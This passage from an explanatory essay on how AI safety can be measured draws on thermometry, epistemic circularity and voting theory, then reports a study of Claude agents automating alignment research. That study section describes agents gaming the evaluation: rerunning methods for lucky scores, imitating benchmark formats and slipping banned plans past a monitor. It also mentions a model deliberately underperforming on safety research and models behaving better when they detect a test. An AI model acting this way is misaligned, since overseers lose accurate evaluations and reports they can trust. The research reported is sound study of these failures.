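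Some standards have had little support beyond agreement with one another. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics got contradictory results using other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength, as NYU's slides put it, "was in their agreement with each other".

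In *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts the history but argues that successful measurement shows more than coherence. Philosophers have no agreed definition of measurement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*), and Isaac uses a strict one, in which a measurement assigns states of the world to points on a scale with distances between them, such as the number line. It succeeds if repeated readings fall close together and methods that rest on different assumptions give the same value.

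His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used the electric charge on drops of oil, where jitter interfered with his measurements. Other physicists used the light from hot bodies or the blue of the sky. They all assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement doesn't prove that it does. But none of them assumed a value for the constant, and they arrived at similar values. Early measurements gave the constant to two or three digits, and by 2014 physicists knew it to at least nine.

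Isaac argues that people can't produce such a result by adjusting their concepts. A biologist who finds that guinea pigs don't fit the category of rodents can redraw the category, but a physicist whose readings are six degrees apart can't change the distance between those numbers. The readings will converge only if something in the world is stable enough. He concludes that measurement reveals fixed points and the distances between them, even if scientists later change their theory of what the points are.

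The two sides disagree about official timekeeping, which is a closer case. Timekeepers average many atomic clocks and give more weight to those that have matched earlier averages, much as Dawid and Skene's method gives more weight to raters who match the consensus. The philosopher Eran Tal takes the result to show that the clocks are stable relative to one another. Isaac replies that timekeepers also check the clocks against caesium atoms, which define the second, so the average depends on something other than the clocks being averaged.

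Isaac's argument is convincing for temperature but gives less support to measurements of safety. By his definition, labelling answers "safe" or "unsafe" isn't measurement, because a developer can always make the labels fit by redrawing the category. A refusal rate can be very precise, but only about how often a model refuses. To get the kind of evidence Isaac describes, a developer would need methods with different assumptions, such as expert review and records of harm after release, to give similar distances between the same models.

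### The driver and her fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a check that resembles epistemic iteration but achieves nothing. A driver, Roxanne, has a fuel gauge that works, though she has no evidence about whether it does. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right. The next day it reads "¼", and she concludes that the tank is a quarter full and the gauge is right again. In Barnett's (2013) version, from *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she has counted every reading as correct after ten days and infers that the gauge is reliable.

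Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so each step seems justified under the theory. But she has never checked the gauge against a dipstick or any other independent measure.

Her record is worthless as evidence because a broken gauge would have produced it too. In terms of probability,

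new odds that the gauge is reliable = old odds × P(record if reliable) / P(record if unreliable).

Her method counts every reading as a match, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same however many days she repeats it. In Regnault's test the two probabilities differ, because thermometers of an accurate type must agree closely and those of an inaccurate type may not. If the inaccurate type would agree half the time (an invented figure), agreement doubles the odds that the type is accurate. A clear disagreement, which Regnault found among mercury thermometers, reduces those odds to nearly zero.

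### Easy knowledge

The philosopher Stewart Cohen showed that the difficulty extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. On such a theory, we could use the source's own output to establish its reliability, which is much too easy. But if we must first know that a source is reliable, we need a second source to establish that, a third to establish that the second is reliable, and so on. Melchior argues in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* that the only other option is to deny that we always know what follows from things we know.

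Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, blames the lack of risk. He calls an inquiry into a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. The person has no justification for the claim at the start.
2. She knows in advance that the inquiry won't justify rejecting the claim.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the inquiry will justify it.

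Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification allows such inquiries. He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories happen to be true, but the king has learned nothing, since he would have heard similar stories even if the jester had no conquests.

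Jonathan Weisberg argues that Roxanne goes wrong in her final step, when she infers general reliability from ten matches. Under his "no-feedback" rule, roughly, we can't draw a conclusion from intermediate conclusions if the original evidence doesn't support it. Roxanne's original evidence is a list of gauge readings, which doesn't show whether the readings were right. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, uses Weisberg's idea to defend reliabilism. People can apply Roxanne's procedure to good and bad gauges alike, so it often leads to false beliefs, and a reliabilist can reject it as unreliable.

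Faulty generalization from many cases can't be the whole explanation, though. Titelbaum points out that if Roxanne knew her gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would let her "prove" that it was always right.

Barnett argues that Roxanne's reasoning fails at the first step, because she had no right to believe the gauge's reading of the tank and so had no basis for further conclusions. He compares her with Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it.

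Raymond's question shows that being able to fail is not enough to make a check useful. A fool says "no" half the time, so the check can fail. If the three types are equally common, a "yes" raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33 to 40 per cent. But a knave always says "yes" too, so the question can't distinguish the most trustworthy islander from the least. A developer who asks a model whether it is safe has the same problem if the model lies.

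Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that Weisberg's ban is too broad because some reasoning of this kind is legitimate. They propose modest restrictions taken from an older debate in the philosophy of science. Clark Glymour's account of bootstrapping, the best known in that field, lets scientists use parts of a theory to test other parts, provided the evidence could have counted against the hypothesis. Glymour at first allowed a hypothesis to be used in its own test, but he ruled this out after criticism, according to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*.

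Requiring that a test be able to fail is different from requiring that it not rely on the claim it tests. Suppose a chemist assumes that a gas's pressure times its volume, divided by its temperature, is constant. She calculates the constant from one measurement and checks it against a second. Her test relies on the assumption, but it would still fail if the second measurement gave a different value. Roxanne's check meets neither requirement, and Regnault's meets both.

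Melchior's definition of bootstrapping applies even when we use a second instrument. If we check one thermometer with another and conclude that both are reliable, he argues, we have still relied on the readings of the instruments in question. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the second thermometer as correct, but Regnault never had to assume that any reading was true. He needed to know only what his thermometers read. His conclusion, that air thermometers agree, was weaker as a result, and he still had to judge whether they agreed well enough to build on.

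### What thermometry had that AI safety may lack

Developers can copy part of Regnault's method by writing down one admissible definition of safety, building several judges that apply it with different models and prompts, and checking whether the verdicts agree. Every judge must use the same definition, because the principle of single value doesn't hold across contested definitions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed a similar test because its verdicts on the same material varied with the language.

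Thermometry also depended on measurements that were easy to repeat. Regnault could heat the same bath again and take another reading. Developers can repeat their tests even more easily, by sending a model thousands of prompts in an afternoon, but they can't keep releasing a dangerous model to find out how often it causes a disaster. Repeating the tests makes the results more precise, but developers still have to guess how those results relate to the frequency of disasters.

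The early mistakes in thermometry were also tolerable, because an experimenter whose bad thermometer spoiled an experiment could build another. Chang advises starting over when an iteration makes no progress, which assumes that people still can. They can if a chatbot gives poor advice about coughs, but they may not be able to if they have wrongly trusted a very capable system with a power grid or with the training of its successor.

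Safety has some rough fixed points. Any reasonable definition counts a lethal dose as unsafe and a correct answer to a spelling question as safe. But agreement on these cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the ones in between, where most disputes about safety arise. The three thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 but differed by 24 degrees at points between. The fixed points may also move. Societies change their minds about which risks to accept, and a set of test questions loses its value once models have learned the answers.

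Finally, water does not react to the purpose of a measurement. A thermometer can disturb it, as De Luc's did by carrying air back into the water he had purified, but he solved this by leaving the thermometer in the flask while he removed the air. A language model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, and developers may train it until it scores well on the test. Two safety tests that a model can detect could then agree as closely as Regnault's air thermometers did, and both could be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

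## Voting on what counts as safe

A panel that has to decide what "safe" means can't assume that its question has only one answer, whereas Regnault could assume that a hot bath had only one temperature, whichever thermometer he used. The panel must choose the safety criterion as well as apply it, and voting may work well for one task and badly for the other. Political philosophers know this problem well, because citizens vote on what is fair as well as on matters of fact.

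### What Condorcet's theorem needs

Condorcet's 1785 theorem is about a group choosing between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that voters err independently. The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of 11, and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

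Suppose each reviewer on a panel has a 60 per cent chance of letting a chatbot recommend tea with honey for a three-week cough without mentioning a doctor. Then p, the chance that a reviewer votes correctly, is 0.6 under a definition of safety that allows such advice and 0.4 under one that requires a referral. "Competence above one half" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses the standard for judging votes.

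*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) requires that the correct answer not depend on the group or on how it votes. If the right answer were whatever the majority decided, the majority would be right every time, even if all the panel's members tossed coins, and the theorem would give no reason to prefer a large panel to a small one. A rule that people made can meet the requirement if they made it before the vote. The theorem can therefore apply to a panel enforcing a definition adopted by a parliament, but not to one choosing the definition.

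According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual methods of training models on human ratings treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one underlying truth, much as Dawid and Skene's method treats raters' labels.

Philosophers who defend voting as a way to find right answers accept that something other than the vote must determine which answers are right. Joshua Cohen's *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986) describes three parts of this view: an independent standard of correctness, voters who report their beliefs about that standard instead of their personal preferences, and a willingness to treat other people's beliefs as evidence. On this view, a reviewer voting on a chatbot's safety would report what she thinks is safe, which may differ from how she would like the chatbot to treat her.

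David Estlund makes a more modest claim in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argues that a democratic decision can be binding even when it is wrong, if the procedure does better than chance and is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a coin toss would do as well as a vote. He judges a procedure by how well it avoids disasters such as famine and genocide, which any reasonable view counts as bad, so he doesn't need a full theory of justice. A safety panel could similarly show its competence on clear cases such as lethal doses and working malware, but this would be little evidence of its competence on disputed ones.

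### Three consistent reviewers and an inconsistent panel

Even when a panel agrees on a criterion, voting can produce contradictory results. Suppose three reviewers agree to block an answer if and only if it enables serious harm and the help is not freely available elsewhere. They judge one answer as follows.

| | Enables serious harm? | Not freely available elsewhere? | Block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
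| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer has applied the rule correctly, but the panel accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this a discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract existed and most that the defendant broke it, yet most that the defendant is not liable.

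The panel blocks the answer if it votes on the two conditions and lets the rule determine the verdict, but lets the answer through if it votes directly on the verdict. In another of List and Pettit's examples, employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three conditions for doing so, but every employee rejects the sacrifice because each thinks a different condition fails. The problem can also build up over time. A panel that rules on one condition in January and another in June may find in September that its precedents require a verdict most members oppose.

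If the conditions are matters of fact, we can compare how often the two methods go wrong. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time, and all errors are independent. When an answer meets both conditions, voting on the conditions blocks it 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the verdict blocks it 70 per cent of the time. When an answer meets only one condition, voting on the conditions wrongly blocks it 9 per cent of the time, and voting on the verdict wrongly blocks it 7 per cent of the time. Voting on the conditions therefore catches more of the dangerous answers but also blocks more of the acceptable ones. The result could differ if the reviewers were better at judging a whole answer than at judging each condition.

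But "serious" and "freely available" are vague terms. If the reviewers disagree only about what these terms cover, neither method is more accurate, and whoever chooses the method decides whether the panel blocks the answer.

### Why no voting rule escapes

List and Pettit prove that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are consistent, complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation) and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

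The three reviewers show why. Two of them accept "it enables serious harm", two accept "the help is not freely available", and two accept "these are not both true". A rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the panel contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept that both conditions hold, which implies that the answer enables serious harm, a statement it has rejected. The same argument works for larger odd-numbered panels if we add members in pairs with opposite views. On an even-numbered panel, "both are true" and "not both are true" can get equal support, so the rule would have to accept both or neither.

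A panel can escape only by giving something up. List and Pettit describe six ways to do so, and dismiss two of them because they would leave the group with judgements too irrational to act on. The other four are usable:

- **Discussion.** If members' views become similar enough, majority voting is consistent. It is enough that the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side. The three reviewers can't do this, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line. If Reviewer 3 came to think that the help was freely available, they could line up in numerical order, and the majority would agree with Reviewer 2 on everything.
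- **Authority.** A chair can decide the hard cases, but members then no longer count equally.
- **Priority.** The panel can vote on the conditions and derive the verdict. Somebody has to choose which propositions come first, though, and a reviewer who is certain that an answer is harmless may take that as proof that one of the conditions fails.
- **A higher threshold.** With k propositions, the panel can accept only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and they must be consistent. With three propositions the threshold is two thirds. Nothing in the table exceeds it, so this panel would reach no decision.

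The higher threshold, like abstention in consensus sampling, can leave someone who needs an answer without one. Each way out can also favour some members over others, and the panel can't vote on which to use unless it has already settled how to count the votes.

### Can a procedure make an answer right?

So far we have treated a vote as a way to discover or apply a standard. Some philosophers think a fair procedure can sometimes create one. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguishes three kinds of case. Procedural justice is perfect when there is a separate standard for the right outcome and the procedure reliably meets it, as when the person who cuts a cake takes the last piece and so cuts equal shares. It is imperfect when there is a standard but the procedure sometimes fails to meet it, as with criminal trials, which should convict the guilty and nobody else. It is pure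 when there is no separate standard, as in gambling, where any result is fair if people bet freely and nobody cheats.

For some safety questions, any answer a panel reaches by a fair procedure is plausibly right, just as any outcome of a fair bet is fair. One example is how much risk of minor injury a society should accept in return for cheaper travel. Other questions have answers that a vote can't change, such as whether a tenfold overdose would harm a patient. Most proposed criteria mix both kinds of question, so a developer would first have to decide which parts a procedure may settle, and people may disagree about that too.

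In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a single person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases in light of each other. Suppose a reviewer believes that a chatbot should never state the dose of a medicine, but may repeat anything printed on a pharmacy leaflet. Leaflets list doses, so she has to revise one of these principles. In the wider form of the method, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them before settling on a view.

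Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A very powerful AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act on those wishes where they converged. A safety criterion produced this way would leave out today's factual mistakes and include only what better-informed people would agree on. Like consensus sampling, the method would do nothing where there was too little agreement.

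With both methods, the result can depend on the starting point. The reviewer with the leaflet could make her views consistent by dropping either her rule about doses or her rule about leaflets. If she first heard about a poisoning, she may keep the rule about doses, while a colleague who first heard about a patient unable to reach a pharmacist may keep the rule about leaflets. More information would resolve the difference only if it gave both of them a decisive reason to choose the same rule. Otherwise there are at least two stable end points, with different answers blocked under each. Someone who wants only a consistent set of views can accept several end points, but a developer who hoped for one criterion still has to choose.

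Rawls also holds that a pure procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. For example, nobody wins money from a bet they would have accepted but never made. Coherent extrapolated volition is an estimate of what people would conclude after a process they have not gone through, so pure procedural justice can't give it authority. Its authority has to depend on how good the estimate is, which we could check only if we knew what people would want after that process.

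People can also dispute the procedure. They may disagree about whether to count children, animals or future generations, and about which changes to a person are improvements. Yudkowsky's definition calls for extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would wish, so the AI has to estimate how people would want their wishes extrapolated before it can extrapolate them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that real constitutions have the same difficulty, citing the political theorist Jon Elster's argument that the authority to approve a founding process can't exist before the founding.

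Small details of a procedure can also affect its outcome. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated deliberations in which AI agents represented invented people and divided a budget among AI safety priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. In a separate experiment, 746 real people rated using such agents as fairer than giving their views to a single AI, though most preferred to take part themselves. Such ratings show that people accept a procedure, which matters for its legitimacy, but not that it gives everyone equal influence.

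### A constitution from a thousand people

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, collected principles from the public and trained a language model on them. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. They drew on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that AI developers should look for principles people widely regard as fair instead of seeking the true moral theory.

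The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. On the website Polis, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

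To protect minorities, the researchers did not rank statements by their total support. They used the pattern of votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree.

A statement supported by 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.69. One supported by 86 per cent of each group would score 0.74, despite having fewer supporters overall. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would be included. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models.

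They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The two did about equally well at maths, language and helpfulness, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

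The experiment showed that ordinary people can write principles that developers can train on without making a model less capable. It also identified general statements that both opinion groups supported. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, but this may be partly because the wording was general, since people can all vote for a truthful chatbot and mean different things by "truthful". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found conflicting definitions of truthfulness in open-ended comments about AI, and open disagreement about how strict safety limits should be.

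The scoring rule excluded statements that divided the two groups, which are the ones a panel most needs to decide. The researchers did not ask how to weigh one principle against another, so they left conflicts to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that it offers no formal guarantees. The scoring rule partly answers the first objection, but it protects only the groups that appear in the voting pattern and may overlook a small minority within one of them.

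The discursive dilemma can also arise here. Participants voted on each principle separately, as the reviewers voted on the conditions, and the model drew conclusions about particular answers. Most participants might reject a conclusion that follows from principles they each helped to approve.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that started from particular answers instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. This method shows what people want in particular cases, but someone must then infer a general rule. OpenAI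 did not check its proposed rules with the participants, and its internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

Companies also still control the final documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), one of these reviewers, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic openly acknowledged that the document was not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

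### Agreeing on comparisons instead

Perhaps a panel doesn't need a criterion at all. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argues that we can compare two options without knowing what a perfect one would be. Even if the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world, knowing this doesn't help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. The option that most resembles the ideal also isn't always the better one. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. Similarly, a medical answer that contains most of a perfect reply may be more dangerous than a refusal if it leaves out the maximum dose.

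In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how judges often agree on the outcome of a case, and sometimes on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. Reviewers can do this too. One may think that a chatbot should never give medical advice, another that it may do so with a referral, and a third that it mainly has to be useful. All three can agree that, for a three-week cough, recommending tea and a visit to the doctor is better than recommending tea alone. They can then improve the chatbot without settling their dispute.

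The reviewers no longer agree when the chatbot has to choose between that improved answer and a refusal. The first reviewer prefers the refusal and the third prefers the advice, and each ranking follows from an admissible definition. The two models that Huang and colleagues trained are a real example. The public model was less biased, but human raters scored the other model 22 points higher for harmlessness, a lead equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. (One table labels these scores "harmfulness", but in the accompanying text a higher score is better.) That lead was barely statistically significant. If it is real, someone who cares most about bias should call the public model safer, while someone who goes by the raters should choose the other.

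Sen's approach allows a developer to choose either model, as long as no available alternative is better on every admissible definition. This is enough to reject a bad system, and it may be enough for a company that can offer both models and let users decide, but not for a regulator who has to set one rule for everyone. The regulator could hold a vote, which would end the dispute fairly but would not show that the losing side had misunderstood safety.

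Beltoft and colleagues suggest keeping such disputes visible in the constitution by marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision counts as contested if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, comes from an identifiable group, and concerns values rather than facts. For contested provisions, the constitution would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with equal standing, so that a later panel could adopt it. In simulations, the process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the deciding body acted in good faith. The simulations did not test whether real people can separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. Oesterling and colleagues found it difficult even to tell such disputes apart from ambiguous instructions.

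A record of both views also doesn't determine what the model should do. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy it, who might have it present both positions, follow the majority's wording by default, or refer the question to a person. Their choice affects how much help a user with a cough gets.

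## Anthropic's automated researchers: improving models against safety benchmarks

A developer without an agreed definition of safety can still choose a set of tests and try to raise a model's scores on them. AI agents can now do much of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Claude agents at Anthropic that search the literature, propose a training method, try it on a small model, check the score and repeat. The closest thing yet to a working bootstrap is probably an experiment in which a Claude model used this kind of search to train a slightly more capable one.

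### From a literature search to a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to test for. For each failure they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, that still had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed published remedies. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating these steps:

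1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, which checks it against the rules.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post its scores for the other agents to see.

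The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark questions, or on answers written by Claude or any larger model, so they had to get better behaviour out of the small model itself. In the best method for reducing deception, the small model first answers plain questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. It then learns to give the same answers under pressure, such as when a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. It also trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so that it learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

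Chen and colleagues measure success as "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance to a perfect score that training covers:

headroom closed = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half of its headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed on them. If a method closes 90, 90 and 1 per cent on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is only 20 per cent. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions.

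### Results on ten failures

The table gives the best methods' scores from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers also tried each method on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Headroom closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
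| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7× |
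| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method improved the model on this held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and used it to train the larger model, where the gain persisted.

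They also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test for one or more turns, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

Alongside these gains, the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model's abilities are unchanged.

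### The comparison with 28 researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of them, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for 6.4 hours on average. On deception, no human idea closed more than 68 per cent of the headroom, while the agents closed 82 per cent.

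The contest was uneven because people had to submit written plans without testing them, while the agents could see each score and adjust. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it includes some luck. The scoring was also harsh on untested plans. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For deception, the best human plan used the same basic technique as the agents' winner, so much of the agents' lead there may have come from refinement. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents can find promising methods on a scale people can't match, and that people can then improve those methods.

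In a fairer experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. The agents could do without an extra suggestion from an expert, but they still depended on what experts had published. Every run began by surveying human research, and 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy built on a single published technique.

### Cheating by the agents

Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat in research by extracting test labels through a remote interface and by reporting only its best results. In this study, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data, and a monitor afterwards read the records of all 1,601 attempted methods. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent.

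In 26 of the 39 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format in ten attempts and tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer in eight. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one attempt reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

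The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was also a Claude model and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated their intentions. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

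In an earlier project, Anthropic had Claude agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct labels. Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model do the alignment research for a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of the training Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, and the early Opus scores 158.

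Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods, which kept each attempt quick and cheap. It had to reduce ten failures together, since fixing one can make another worse. The score came from Petri audits instead of public benchmarks. For these joint audits, Chen and colleagues adjusted the formula:

score = (number of failures improved / 10) × (geometric mean of the headroom closed on those failures).

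A version that closes half the headroom on eight failures and none on the other two therefore scores 40 per cent. They rejected any version that became significantly worse on one failure, refused harmless requests more often, or showed more signs of recognising the audit as a test.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning data set contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources. One published recipe for open models used about 300,000 preference pairs, and another used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

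A search by a slightly weaker model thus came within seven points of Anthropic's own training on this measure, using a small fraction of the usual data. In the small-model experiments, Petri could serve as an independent test because nobody selected methods by their Petri scores. Here, however, Sonnet 5 selected its data by those scores, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate test of the winner. The 65 per cent is also the best of dozens of noisy results.

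The two models were nearly equal in ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a weak model would cope with a much stronger one. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to the ten failures they measured, but the released model's training had to address many others. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment covered only one step of a bootstrap, and the newly trained Opus did not go on to train a stronger successor, so nobody knows whether faults that the audit missed would build up over several generations.

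### Benchmarks in place of a definition

The agents did not have to define deception or privacy, because people had already written tests for both. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model replies, and checked that the official answers were right and that the questions drew out the intended behaviour. Each benchmark uses one of several acceptable definitions of a contested term. The held-out privacy test, for example, follows the European Union's data protection law, and someone who thinks that law is too strict or too lax would score the same replies differently.

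Chen and colleagues argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because tests chosen in advance determine whether a method works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that people may fail to notice an automated researcher's mistakes on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper went further, attributing the decision to "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later version rightly drops that phrase, since fallible people chose the benchmarks.

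The argument still has force, because people can inspect a few dozen benchmarks much more carefully than 1,601 training methods, and an agent can't raise its score on a fixed benchmark by writing a persuasive report. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, recommends giving such "number-go-up" tasks even to AI systems that people don't trust. But scores are less useful against an agent that holds back, because a low score looks the same whether the problem is hard or the agent isn't trying. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research.

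The main objection is that a benchmark score is only a proxy for safe behaviour, so a search may raise the score without much improving the behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9 per cent). Anthropic similarly reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model on dilemmas resembling a particular safety test improved its score on that test but did not reduce misalignment in held-out audits. Such training is risky because the problem remains but the test no longer detects it.

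### How far the held-out tests answer the objection

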